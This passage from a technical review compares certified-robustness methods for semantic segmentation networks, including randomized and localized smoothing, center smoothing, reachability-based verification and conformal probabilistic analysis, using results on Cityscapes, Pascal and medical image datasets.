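| Cityscapes | 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.21 | 0.65 / 0.28 |
| Cityscapes | 0.67 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.47 / 0.15 |
| Pascal-Context | 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.22 | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.48 |
| Pascal-Context | 0.34 | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.32 |
| Pascal-Context | 0.67 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.15 |

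They report a mean gain of 21 points in accuracy and 14 in mIoU, which matches the average difference between SegCertify and the ViT over the six rows. However, there is a loss of 11 points on Cityscapes at the smallest radius. The mean gain also includes the effect of switching networks, and is only 9.5 points when both methods use the same HRNet.

The larger problem is that the baseline, SegCertify, had to segment full-size images at the two larger radii with two or four times the noise its network was trained on. SegCertify's results on half-size images, 0.86 at a radius of 0.34 and 0.82 at a radius of 0.82, are far above those of the denoised ViT. In image classification, where the competing networks were trained to handle strong noise, denoising did best at small radii. At a radius of 3, Carlini and colleagues certified 13% of ImageNet images, compared with 23% for the best competitor.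 The gains at high noise in the table therefore probably come more from how SegCertify was run than from denoising.

Denoising solves the problem of confident mistakes. On Cityscapes, the ViT abstains on 24%, 36% and 53% of pixels at the three radii, and nearly all the labels it returns are correct.

Low resolution explains part of the loss on street scenes. The diffusion model accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels, so each of its pixels covers an area 8 pixels wide and 4 pixels high in a Cityscapes image. A distant pole 8 pixels wide shrinks to a width of one pixel. Enlarging the denoised image cannot restore the lost detail, and segmenting it at a smaller size works better. At a radius of 0.17, an HRNet trained on clean images has an accuracy of 0.58 at full size and 0.78 at quarter size.

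### Medical images

The same group applied the method to medical images in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023). Structures in medical images are often large, and the images are closer in size to what the denoiser accepts. The group used three sets of chest X-rays (247 images from JSRT, 138 from Montgomery and 662 from Shenzhen), 2,694 photographs of skin lesions and 612 colonoscopy images. They kept the diffusion model trained on everyday photographs. Their main metric is the Dice score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which is never lower than IoU.

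These are the Dice scores for ResUNet++, the most robust of the three networks they tested:

| Structure | SegCertify, 0.17 | Denoised, 0.17 | Denoised, 0.34 | SegCertify, 0.67 | Denoised, 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (JSRT) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Heart (JSRT) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Clavicles (JSRT) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Skin lesions | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

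Results hold up under strong noise for large organs but not for the thin clavicles. The network also matters. On the Shenzhen X-rays, DeepLabV2 fell from 0.80 at the smallest radius to 0.04 at the largest, while ResUNet++ only fell from 0.95 to 0.90. SegCertify again used networks trained at σ = 0.25 for every noise level, so its collapse at radius 0.67 is a weak basis for comparison.

Like SegCertify's mIoU, these scores exclude abstained pixels, so they are not worst-case bounds. At a radius of 0.17, Laousy and colleagues' denoised model abstains on 5% of the JSRT pixels and has a clavicle IoU of 0.65. Suppose the clavicles fill 2% of an image and the model abstains on 5%, all of it background. Even if the model certifies every other pixel correctly, the guaranteed IoU is only 2/(2 + 5), or 29%, because the abstained pixels could all be misclassified as clavicle.

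### Accepting a coarser class

Denoising leaves many pixels at the edges of objects uncertified. Anani and colleagues observed in 2024 that the votes at such pixels often split between related classes, such as person and rider. Their method, AdaptiveCertify, arranges the 19 Cityscapes classes in a hierarchy. "Bus", for example, belongs to "vehicle", which belongs to "dynamic obstacle". If a pixel's votes split between bus and car, they can all count as votes for "vehicle".

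The algorithm picks each pixel's level from the same 10 noisy copies that it uses to choose the candidate class. It averages the network's class probabilities over these copies and takes the gap between the top two classes. If the gap is large, it keeps the fine class, and if the gap is smaller, it moves the pixel to a coarser level. For Cityscapes, it appears to keep the fine class when the gap exceeds 0.25 and to move all other pixels up one level. The algorithm then draws new copies to keep the test valid. It converts each vote to the chosen level and applies the same kind of test as SegCertify.

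For example, a pixel might lie on the edge of a parked car with a truck behind it. In the first 10 copies, the average probabilities are 0.50 for car, 0.41 for truck and 0.09 for building. The gap between car and truck is 0.09, so AdaptiveCertify will test the label "vehicle". Of 100 new votes, 57 are for car, 42 for truck and 1 for building. SegCertify needs 98 votes for one class to pass the strictest level at τ = 0.75, so it abstains. AdaptiveCertify counts 99 votes for "vehicle" and certifies that label at a radius of 0.17. An attack within that radius may still change the most common vote from car to truck, but it cannot take the majority away from vehicles.

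The selection rule can return a coarser label even when a finer one could be certified. If the network gives car a probability of 0.55 and truck 0.40 in every copy, all 100 votes are for car, but the algorithm returns "vehicle" because the gap is only 0.15. A simpler rule avoids this by using the first sample only to choose the candidate class, then returning the finest label that passes the test, whether that is the candidate or one of its parent groups. This does not increase the chance of a false certificate, because every vote for a class is also a vote for its parent groups. A label that is too fine can pass only if the coarsest label that should fail also passes, and the test already limits the probability of that.

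### Measuring the information in a label

A model could certify almost everything by calling every pixel "obstacle". Anani and colleagues therefore score coarse labels lower. A correct certified label v earns

$$1-\frac{\log G(v)}{\log K},$$

where G(v) is the number of fine classes that v covers and K is the number of fine classes in total. Wrong labels and abstentions earn nothing, and the average over all pixels is the certified information gain (CIG). With 19 classes, "car" earns 1, a group of two classes 0.76 and a group of six 0.39. For SegCertify, which uses only fine classes, CIG equals certified accuracy.

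On 200 images per dataset at a radius of 0.17, the results were:

| Dataset | CIG, SegCertify | CIG, AdaptiveCertify | Abstentions, SegCertify | Abstentions, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 7% | 5% |
| ACDC (street scenes in fog, rain, snow or darkness) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 21% | 16% |
| Pascal-Context | 0.57 | 0.58 | 20% | 16% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K (171 classes) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 20% | 13% |

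The abstention rate falls by a fifth to a third, but CIG rises by only one or two points. At class boundaries in Cityscapes, abstentions fall from 19.3% to 13.7%. Anani and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise CIG on the first 100 test images, which overlap with the evaluation images. The overlap doesn't affect the certificates, but it may account for some of the small gain in CIG.

### What a coarser label does to IoU, and whether a car can use it

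Anani and colleagues report no mIoU for AdaptiveCertify, and the standard definition doesn't cover pixels with coarse labels such as "vehicle", but a worst-case bound can still use them. A pixel certified as "vehicle" counts as uncertified when bounding the IoU of "car", since the attacker may be able to make it a car or a truck. It still helps to bound the IoU of "person", because the attacker cannot turn it into a person. Coarse labels therefore tighten the bounds for classes outside the group, though the effect is modest. In the earlier example with 16,000 certified person pixels, 226,687 uncertified pixels of other classes limited the guaranteed person IoU to 6.5%. The relative reduction in abstentions on Cityscapes was 29%, and if that share of the uncertified pixels gained a label such as "vehicle", the guarantee would rise to 8.8%.

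Bounds for a group of classes improve more. Suppose 2,500 of the 4,000 uncertified person pixels in that image are certified as "human", which covers person and rider. The bound on the person FNR stays at 20%, but at most 7.5% of the person pixels can lose the label "human". For emergency braking, the 7.5% bound is arguably more relevant.

Anani and colleagues argue that a self-driving car benefits more from knowing whether an area is drivable than from an abstention. Their hierarchy only partly supports this. The label "vehicle" is enough for the car to avoid hitting an object, but not to predict how the object will move, since a bicycle and a bus move differently. But "road" has no parent group, so a pixel whose votes split between road and sidewalk stays uncertified, and such pixels are often where the drivable area ends. If the planning software needs only broad groups, it is simpler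 to use them for every pixel. Anani and colleagues found that this certifies more pixels than AdaptiveCertify but gives a lower CIG.

### Where smoothed results stand

On Cityscapes, SegCertify with well-chosen settings still seems to give the best smoothed accuracies. Besides the half-size results, Anani and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.86 at a radius of 0.41, using 500 votes and τ = 0.95. On Pascal-Context, if the radii for the two methods are comparable, denoising is clearly more accurate at a radius of 0.17, with 0.67 against SegCertify's 0.57. At a radius of 0.34, denoising has an accuracy of 0.54, while SegCertify has 0.53 at the larger radius of 0.41.

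More recent work has mostly taken other approaches. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) makes the classifier robust to the distortions a denoiser introduces, but tests this only on datasets with one label per image. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) certifies segmentation networks using randomly sampled perturbations, so its guarantee covers typical perturbations but not the worst one. Massena and colleagues describe another smoothing method that improves on SegCertify by using the fact that a pixel's label depends mostly on nearby parts of the image.

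## Localized smoothing: one perturbed image must attack every pixel

SegCertify and its extensions treat each pixel separately, as if the attacker could use a different perturbed image for each one. Localized smoothing, a method by Schuchardt and colleagues, uses a different pattern of noise for each part of the image. The votes then show how sensitive a label is to changes in each region, which is the information required for a collective certificate.

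### Combining the certificates of single pixels

The recipe starts with a base certificate for every pixel n, meaning a set Hₙ of images on which that pixel provably keeps its label. Any certification method can supply these sets. If 𝔹 is the set of images within the attacker's budget, then

$$\min_{\tilde X\in\mathbb B}\sum_n \mathbf 1\big[n\text{ keeps its label}\big]\;\ge\;\min_{\tilde X\in\mathbb B}\sum_n\mathbf 1\big[\tilde X\in H_n\big]\;\ge\;\sum_n\min_{\tilde X\in\mathbb B}\mathbf 1\big[\tilde X\in H_n\big].$$

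The left side is the true worst case, and the right side is the per-pixel bound that SegCertify computes. The middle expression replaces each real label with its certificate but still limits the attacker to one image. This middle value is the target of a collective certificate.

If every Hₙ is an l2 ball, the middle value is no better than the right-hand one, because a single image at distance ε lies outside every ball of smaller radius. The attacker has to choose which pixels to attack only if different pixels are vulnerable to changes in different parts of the image.

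### Labels that depend on part of the image

Some networks compute each label from a fixed part of the input, called the label's receptive field. Changes outside this field cannot affect the label, so the base certificate can ignore them. In a certificate for graphs, first published in 2021, Schuchardt and colleagues strengthen the middle expression by resetting everything outside the receptive field to its original value before checking whether X̃ lies in Hₙ.

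Suppose an image has 16 regions with separate receptive fields, and flipping the labels in any one of them takes a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.1. Flipping k regions takes a norm of 0.1√k, because the squared norms add up. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.25 can therefore flip at most six regions, so at least ten keep their labels. The per-pixel count would certify none of the 16, because the budget is large enough to flip any one region on its own.

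The gains on graphs were also large with a base certificate that analyses the network's equations instead of using randomized smoothing. The average number of certifiable changes on the Citeseer citation graph rose from 17 to 971. The advantage disappears if the attacker can add edges, because a new edge can bring any node into another's neighbourhood.

Segmentation networks rarely have such small receptive fields, but many classify each pixel mostly from the area around it, even if the whole image has some influence. Schuchardt and colleagues call this soft locality.

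### Little noise nearby, more noise far away

To use soft locality, localized smoothing divides the image into a grid. To label the pixels in one cell, it adds weak noise to that cell and progressively stronger noise to cells farther away. It segments many of these noisy copies, keeps only the votes for the pixels in that cell, and repeats this for the next cell with a new noise pattern. Combining the cells gives the full segmentation.

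The weak noise preserves the details that matter most for a label. The strong noise protects the label against changes elsewhere, and if the network hardly uses those regions, it costs few votes. If σ_d is the noise on colour value d, and q is the winning class's vote share at pixel n, the label is safe against every perturbation δ with

$$\sum_d w_d\,\delta_d^2<\eta,\qquad w_d=\frac{1}{\sigma_d^2},\qquad \eta=\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)^2.$$

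The weight w_d sets how much a change to value d adds to a total, and the label is guaranteed not to change while that total stays below η. With the same σ everywhere, the condition becomes ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(q), where the right-hand side is the ordinary radius. With different noise levels, the safe set is an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions with little noise and wide in directions with a lot. Infinite noise on a value gives it a weight of zero, so changes to it don't count, and receptive-field certificates are therefore a special case.

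Sampling differs slightly from SegCertify's. Each pixel gets its own lower confidence bound on q, and the model abstains on a pixel only if its bound is 50% or less. The guarantee is about the majority label, so it avoids the error in SegCertify's stated guarantee.

### An example with two regions

An example image has 100 pixels in its left half and 100 in its right. For labels on the left, the noise is 0.2 on the left and 0.6 on the right, and for labels on the right these values are swapped. The weights are then 1/0.2² = 25 for the half containing the label and 1/0.6² ≈ 2.78 for the other half. If the winning class has 93.3% of the votes at every pixel, then Φ⁻¹(q) = 1.5 and η = 2.25.

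An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.35 can distribute a squared length of 0.1225 between the halves:

| Squared budget, left / right | Total against left labels | Total against right labels | Labels that may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1225 / 0 | 3.06 | 0.34 | left half |
| 0.061 / 0.061 | 1.70 | 1.70 | none |
| 0 / 0.1225 | 0.34 | 3.06 | right half |

A per-pixel bound certifies none of the 200 pixels, because the attacker can reach 2.25 at any single pixel. The collective certificate covers 100 of them, because no way of dividing the perturbation between the two halves reaches 2.25 in both. Breaking both halves would take a perturbation with a squared length of at least 0.081 in each, so its total length would be at least 0.40.

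This example doesn't show that localized smoothing is better than ordinary smoothing. With uniform noise of 0.2 and the same votes, the radius would be 0.30 and no pixel would be certified at 0.35. But uniform noise of 0.25 would raise the radius to 0.375 and certify all 200. Localized smoothing helps only if raising the nearby noise from 0.2 to 0.25 reduces accuracy more than the much stronger noise far away does. Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge this, so their experiments compare accuracy and robustness together.

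### Finding the attacker's best split

For a real image, finding the most harmful split is an optimisation problem. Let b_d be the squared change to colour value d, and let tₙ be 1 if pixel n is still certified and 0 if it is not. The number of certified pixels is

$$\min_{b\ge 0,\;t_n\in\{0,1\}}\;\sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d w^{(n)}_d b_d\ge(1-t_n)\,\eta_n\ \text{ for all }n,\qquad \sum_d b_d\le\varepsilon^2.$$

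The first constraint allows tₙ = 0 only if the weighted changes reach the pixel's threshold. The second limits the total budget. The program mixes continuous and yes-or-no variables, so it is a mixed-integer linear program. It has one variable for each colour value and one for each pixel. A half-size Cityscapes image has about 1.6 million colour values and 524,000 pixels, and a program of that size can take very long to solve.

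The grid makes the program much smaller. All colour values in a cell have the same noise, so one budget variable per cell is enough. The pixels in a cell also share their weights and differ only in η. If η is rounded down to a limited number of levels, pixels in a cell with the same level can share a variable. With 24 cells and 2,048 levels, this reduces 2.1 million variables to about 49,000. Rounding down can only weaken the certificate, so the bound stays valid.

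Schuchardt and colleagues then let tₙ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that a solver can handle in seconds. This weakens the bound, because the attacker can now partly break a pixel. In the two-region example at ε = 0.35, the relaxed program certifies 49 pixels instead of 100.

At ε = 0.2, it would even count 49 pixels as lost, though no permitted attack can change them. To prevent this, they first set aside every pixel that would not change even if the attacker used the whole budget where that pixel's weight is highest, then solve the program for the rest.

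The sum can also cover only some of the pixels. For certified accuracy, it covers the pixels that the model labels correctly on the clean image. If it covers only the correctly labelled person pixels, the result gives an upper limit on the person FNR. However, a distant pedestrian often fits in a single grid cell, so all the pedestrian's pixels have the same weights. The attacker then does best by putting the whole perturbation in that cell, and the collective certificate gives the same count as certifying each pixel separately. The collective certificate helps more with large objects or with several people spread across the image.

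### Results on Pascal VOC

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on 100 Pascal VOC images, reduced to 166 by 250 pixels, with a U-Net, a common segmentation architecture. They trained separate networks for many noise levels and measured each model's pooled mIoU and average certifiable radius, which is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against budget. For example, if a model certifies 80% of pixels up to a budget of 0.2 and 40% from there to 0.4, its average certifiable radius is 0.24. One method clearly beats another if it is better on both measures.

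The first experiment used a strictly local network, which divided each image into a 2 by 2 grid and segmented each cell with the other three blanked out. Localized smoothing had the same mIoU as SegCertify, and its average certifiable radius was up to 22.4 "percentage points" larger. That is an odd unit for a length, and the figure could mean either 0.224 or 22.4%.

Both methods used the same blanked-out network, so the result confirms that the collective certificate works but doesn't show that such a network is worth using. Processing one quarter of the image at a time probably makes it less accurate than the ordinary U-Net.

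The second experiment used the ordinary U-Net with a 3 by 5 grid and 10,240 noisy copies per cell. With the same number of votes per pixel, localized smoothing was better than SegCertify at every mIoU above 35.3%. For example, SegCertify with uniform noise of 0.1 had an mIoU of 46.3% and an average certifiable radius of 0.24. A localized model with noise levels between 0.09 and 0.2 had an average radius of 0.25 and an mIoU 6.1 points higher.

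Most of the gain in certified budget comes from the linear program. For a model with noise levels between 0.15 and 1.0, counting the base certificates pixel by pixel certified nothing beyond a budget of 0.45, while the linear program extended this to 1.15. Even if all 10,240 votes agree, the confidence bound on the vote share is only about 99.85%, because it has to allow for 41,500 pixels. This gives a radius of 2.97σ, or 0.45 at the weakest noise level of 0.15. To certify larger budgets, the certificate has to use the fact that the attacker cannot concentrate the whole budget in every cell at once.

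This comparison gave each pixel the same number of votes, but localized smoothing had to segment 15 times as many images. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore also let SegCertify use all 153,600 copies for every pixel. SegCertify then did better over most of the range, and localized smoothing kept its advantage only for models with an mIoU between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%. The extra votes help because they tighten the confidence bound. By the calculation above, a unanimous pixel's radius grows by 25%, from 2.97σ to 3.72σ.

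The strictly local network avoids the extra sampling because noise outside a cell doesn't affect that cell's labels, so one set of noisy copies can be used for all four cells. In this case, the collective certificate improves on SegCertify with almost no extra computation.

### Cityscapes and the limits of locality

The results on street scenes were much worse. Schuchardt and colleagues tested DeepLabv3, an architecture designed to take in a wide context, on 50 half-size Cityscapes images with a 4 by 6 grid. With 6,400 votes per pixel, or 153,600 in total, localized smoothing gave stronger certificates than SegCertify only for models with an mIoU below 0.11. Using 153,600 votes per pixel, the same number as SegCertify, raised that limit to 0.21, but models this inaccurate are of no practical use.

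Segmenting 153,600 noisy copies took 1,204 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, the version with 153,600 votes for every pixel would need about eight hours per image. Solving the linear program took 2.8 seconds for each budget. Massena and colleagues left localized smoothing out of their speed comparison because it takes so long to run. Their method shares the attacker's budget among the pixels through a Lipschitz bound and needs no sampling.

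Much of the running time comes from the sample size. With 100 votes per pixel, as in SegCertify's original experiments, 24 cells would need 2,400 copies and about 19 seconds. But a unanimous vote would then certify only about a third of the radius it certifies with 6,400 votes.

Schuchardt and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the poor results. They trained the Cityscapes networks with uniform noise but tested them with localized noise, which may have reduced accuracy or made the votes less consistent. The noise pattern, which depends only on the distance between grid cells, may not match the regions the network uses. DeepLabv3 may also be less local than U-Net. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Training with localized noise would be an obvious next test, since they did so on Pascal VOC and the results there were better.

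They conclude that not all models fit their distance-based assumption, particularly in image segmentation, and that labelling the nodes of a graph suits the method better. On Citeseer, localized smoothing gave average certifiable radii up to three times those of uniform smoothing, with higher accuracy. They call for research into networks that are both local and accurate, and suggest base certificates that need no sampling, which would remove the largest computational burden.

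Localized smoothing can in principle always match SegCertify, because a grid with a single cell is ordinary smoothing. But someone has to test for each network whether a finer grid helps.

### Center smoothing: certifying the whole output at once

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, treat a complete segmentation as a single point and measure how far an attack can move it, instead of combining pixel certificates. The distance between two segmentations can be the number of pixels on which they differ or, for one class, 1 − IoU.

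The smoothed model segments many noisy copies and outputs the centre of the smallest ball, under this distance, that contains at least half of the results. To certify the output against attacks of length ε, the method finds a radius R large enough that the ball of radius R around that centre would still contain more than half of the noisy results after any such attack.

The attacked image has its own smallest ball, whose radius cannot exceed R. After the attack, both balls contain at least half of the results and one contains more than half, so they must share a result, and their centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the exact centre is usually too hard, so Kumar and Goldstein pick the noisy result with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the guarantee to 3R.

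For an attack whose size equals the noise level (ε = σ), the ball has to contain about 87% of the noisy segmentations of the clean image. If 87% of them differ from the centre in at most 5% of their pixels, an attack can change at most 15% of the output. The certificate doesn't identify those pixels, so the accuracy bound has to cover the case where all of them were correct before the attack. If the clean output is 85% correct, the certified accuracy is 70%.

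Center smoothing has a weakness in segmentation. If every noisy copy gets a different 5% of pixels wrong, a majority vote removes nearly all of these errors and can certify the pixels. With center smoothing, each noisy result still differs from the others, so R doesn't shrink to zero even for a tiny attack. In the Pascal VOC experiment with the strictly local U-Net, both SegCertify and localized smoothing gave better combinations of mIoU and certified radius than center smoothing.

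Kumar and Goldstein name segmentation as an application, but their main experiments are on face detection, image generation and image reconstruction. For face detection, they used σ = ε/2 and budgets up to 0.5. The median certificate guaranteed at least 80% overlap between the boxes detected before and after an attack.

The same approach could bound a class IoU directly. The distance 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the attacked output to the true labels is at most the clean output's distance plus the certified change. If a network's "person" mask has an IoU of 0.8 with the truth, and an attack can change the mask by a distance of at most 0.3, the IoU under attack is at least 0.5. This bound doesn't have to treat every uncertified pixel elsewhere in the image as a possible false positive, as the bound derived from SegCertify's pixels does. But a guarantee of 3R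 is useful only if the noisy masks agree closely, because an R of one third allows an IoU of zero. The masks of small or distant people may well vary by more than that.

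## Formal verification and sampling-based reachability

Formal verification certifies the network itself, whereas smoothing certifies a majority vote over the network's outputs on noisy images. The approach, called reachability analysis, computes a set containing every output the network can produce on any permitted image, then determines which labels each pixel can take. It involves no noise and no failure probability, but so far it works only on small networks. A newer variant handles street-scene networks by sampling perturbed images, but its guarantee is much weaker.

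### Pushing a set of images through the network

NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, describes the permitted images as a star set. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all x of the form

$$x=c+\sum_i\alpha_i v_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad P\alpha\le q.$$

Here c is the clean image, each vᵢ is a direction in which the attacker can change it, and the inequalities limit the amounts αᵢ. This form can represent an l∞ attack exactly, with one direction per colour value, but not an l2 ball, because linear inequalities describe only shapes with flat sides.

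Convolutions, average pooling and most upsampling layers are linear, so the tool can compute their output exactly by applying them to c and to each vᵢ and leaving the constraints unchanged. ReLU layers are harder because they replace negative values with zero. Suppose a neuron's value is z = 0.2 + 0.5α, with α between −1 and 1, so that z ranges from −0.3 to 0.7. An exact analysis splits the set at α = −0.4, with an output of zero below that point and z above it. Each neuron that can change sign may double the number of sets, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion sets.

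An approximate analysis keeps one set and encloses the true outputs y in a triangle:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le 0.7\,(z+0.3).$$

At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.21. This slack accumulates from layer to layer. The final set still contains every real output, so any proof based on it is valid, but it may also contain outputs that no image produces.

After the last layer, the tool finds the range of every logit at every pixel. A pixel is robust if the lowest possible logit of its predicted class is above the highest possible logit of every other class. If road ranges from 2.5 to 3.5 and sidewalk from 1.7 to 2.7, the ranges overlap and the tool marks the pixel as unknown, even though it may be robust. For example, if the logits are 3 + 0.5α and 2.2 + 0.5α, the road logit is always 0.8 higher. The star set records that both logits depend on the same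 α, so bounding the difference between them would certify the pixel.

Hashemi and colleagues call the share of robust pixels the robustness value. It measures stability rather than accuracy, because it includes pixels whose label is wrong but cannot change. Certified pixel accuracy counts only the robust pixels that are correctly labelled.

For class IoU, the ranges can rule out some classes for an unknown pixel, which SegCertify's certificates cannot do. An unknown pixel can become "person" only if its highest possible person logit reaches the lowest possible logit of every other class. In the earlier example with a guaranteed person IoU of 6.5%, if the ranges showed that only 5,000 of the uncertified pixels of other classes could become person, the guarantee would rise to 16,000/25,500, or 63%.

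### Solving fewer linear programs

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) brought reachability analysis to segmentation and extended NNV to the layers that enlarge a network's output back to image size, such as transposed convolutions. It measured the percentage of pixels that provably keep their label and a robust variant of IoU. The test data included M2NIST, whose images each contain several handwritten digits.

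The paper also made the analysis faster. Drawing the triangle for a neuron requires lower and upper bounds on its value, and finding the tightest bounds requires solving linear programs. Relaxed reachability lets the user choose what percentage of these programs to solve. Using looser bounds for the remaining neurons makes the final set larger but keeps it valid.

Relaxation speeds up the analysis, but the number of proofs lost varies. Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with only five inputs and 300 neurons. For one safety property, the approximate analysis proved 10 of 20 cases in 0.69 seconds on average. With a relaxation setting of 50%, it took 0.30 seconds but proved only one. On a set of small control networks, the same setting cut the time from 0.14 to 0.08 seconds and still proved all 32 cases that the full analysis had proved.

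Tran and colleagues found that networks with average pooling, transposed convolutions and few ReLU layers were accurate, more robust and easier to verify. Average pooling and transposed convolution are linear operations, so the star set passes through them without loss of precision.

### From 1,457 pixels to no segmentation at all

The verification community runs an annual competition in which tools try to prove or refute stated properties within a time limit. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a segmentation benchmark that two engineers at the carmaker Changan proposed. It uses photographs of cars from the Carvana dataset, shrunk to 31 by 47 pixels, and two simplified versions of U-Net. One has four convolutional layers, and the other adds a pooling layer and an upsampling layer.

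The task was to prove that more than 1,314 of the 1,457 pixels, about 90%, stay correct when an attacker changes every colour value by up to 1 or 3 grey levels. Each tool had 300 seconds per image. The 16 images came from those on which the networks already labelled about 99% of pixels correctly. The reference mask was "model-produced", so "correct" here means agreeing with a model's output rather than with human annotation.

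The benchmark builds the count of correct pixels into the network as its only output, so a proof is a collective certificate. The set of changes up to one grey level includes some perturbations with an l2 length of 0.26, but it includes all perturbations only up to an l2 length of 0.004, which corresponds to changing a single value by one level.

Only four of the eleven tools in the 2022 competition entered this benchmark, and one of them, CGDTest, only searches for counterexamples. A full-size Cityscapes image has more than 1,400 times as many pixels as the benchmark's images.

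Four years later, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) no longer includes the benchmark. It lists 30 benchmarks, and none of those with a written description is a segmentation task. The closest uses a small object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels and requires a tool to prove only that at least one predicted box still identifies the object, which is far less than proving the label of every pixel.

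The tools are strong on problems with few outputs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network and, where the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. But even a single label can be hard to certify. On one network for 32×32-pixel images, α,β-CROWN left 14% of 10,000 questions unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

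NNV3, the 2026 version of NNV, supports segmentation networks, while 13 of the 16 tools in Tumlin and colleagues' comparison do not. However, Tumlin and colleagues report no new exact results on segmentation and write that exact verification cannot handle high-dimensional segmentation. A test on image classifiers suggests why. On 30 deliberately difficult questions about networks with 3,000 to 7,000 ReLU activations, NNV3's approximate analysis found 10 counterexamples and left the other 20 questions open, so it proved none of the properties. The Carvana networks are much larger, with at least 275,000 neurons. NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode for problems of this size.

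### Calibrating a set of outputs

The probabilistic mode builds on work by Hashemi and colleagues, who treat the network as a black box and use conformal inference, a statistical method for turning a sample into a prediction with guaranteed coverage. Their basic procedure has five steps:

1. Draw perturbed images at random from the permitted set and run the network on each.
2. Use some of the outputs to fix a centre and a scale for every logit, namely its average and its largest deviation from that average.
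3. For each of the other outputs, the calibration sample, find the logit that deviates most from its centre relative to its scale, and record that ratio.
4. Take the second-largest recorded ratio, R.
5. Predict that every logit will stay within R times its scale of its centre.

The method then uses the logit ranges from step 5 to determine which pixels count as robust, as in exact reachability. Each image contributes a single number that covers all its logits, so the method needs no correction for testing millions of pixels.

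With 8,000 calibration images, the method guarantees with 99.7% confidence that the predicted set contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of images drawn from the same distribution. At most one calibration image had an output outside the set. If more than 0.1% of all images did, the probability of so few misses among 8,000 would be at most 0.3%.

A set that bounds each logit separately ignores how the logits vary together, so it can be much too large. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, an earlier 2025 paper by the same group, trained a small network to imitate the large one, computed the small network's reachable set with NNV, and enlarged that set to cover the imitation error. This method works only for l∞ attacks on a limited number of values. When Hashemi and colleagues tried larger perturbation sets, NNV ran out of time or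 memory.

Their replacement, the clipping block, needs no training. It takes about 4,000 sampled outputs, compresses them to a few principal directions, and forms their convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the samples. It then moves each calibration output to a nearby point of the hull and records the error. Conformal inference bounds that error, and the final set is the hull enlarged by the bound. The errors are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the set is tighter. The last step reduces this set to a separate range for each logit, which discards much of the hull's shape.

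| Dataset | Network | Image size | Parameters | Coverage | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | U-Net | 512 × 512 | 14.8 million | 99.9% | 5.6 |
| OCTA-500 (retinal scans) | U-Net | 304 × 304 | 5.5 million | 99.9% | 9.8 |
| CamVid (street scenes) | BiSeNet | 720 × 960 | 12.5 million | 99.9% | 18.3 |
| Cityscapes | HRNetV2 | 1024 × 2048 | 65.9 million | 99% | 3.5 |

The confidence is 99.7% in every row. The Cityscapes run used the basic procedure with only 921 calibration images, which explains its lower coverage and shorter time. Running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process the samples and hardly at all on the size of the perturbation.

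Tumlin and colleagues applied the earlier imitation method to a small object detector. Using 9,230 calibration images, they found that all three properties they tested held, with 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence. Each property took about two minutes to check. They warn that the computed reachable set "may omit the outputs of some inputs".

### An attack that the samples never find

Hashemi and colleagues define a robust pixel as one that keeps its label under all permitted perturbations, but their method shows this only for most perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution, which in their case is uniform. Because SegCertify relies on random draws, it can also produce a false certificate, but a correct certificate covers every attack within the radius.

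Suppose a network labels every person pixel in a Cityscapes image as road once a perturbation moves the image by 0.05 in one particular direction. An attacker who can compute gradients may well find that direction, and an l2 budget of 0.17 is more than three times the size required. A perturbation drawn uniformly from within the same budget is spread over 6.3 million colour values, so its component along any given direction is typically about 0.00007. The chance that this component reaches 0.05 is less than one in 10^100,000. No sample will contain the attack, so the method can report every person pixel as robust. Its probabilistic guarantee would be true even though the person FNR under attack would be 100%.

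Raising the coverage from 99.9% to 99.9999% would not help, because dangerous perturbations make up far too small a share for any realistic sample to reveal them. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a variant of conformal inference that allows for distribution shift. It may protect against moderate shifts, such as noise somewhat stronger than expected. But an attacker who always picks the same perturbation produces a distribution about as far from uniform as possible.

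The same gap undermines their comparison with smoothing on 200 Cityscapes images. The percentages are the pixels that each method fails to certify:

| Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
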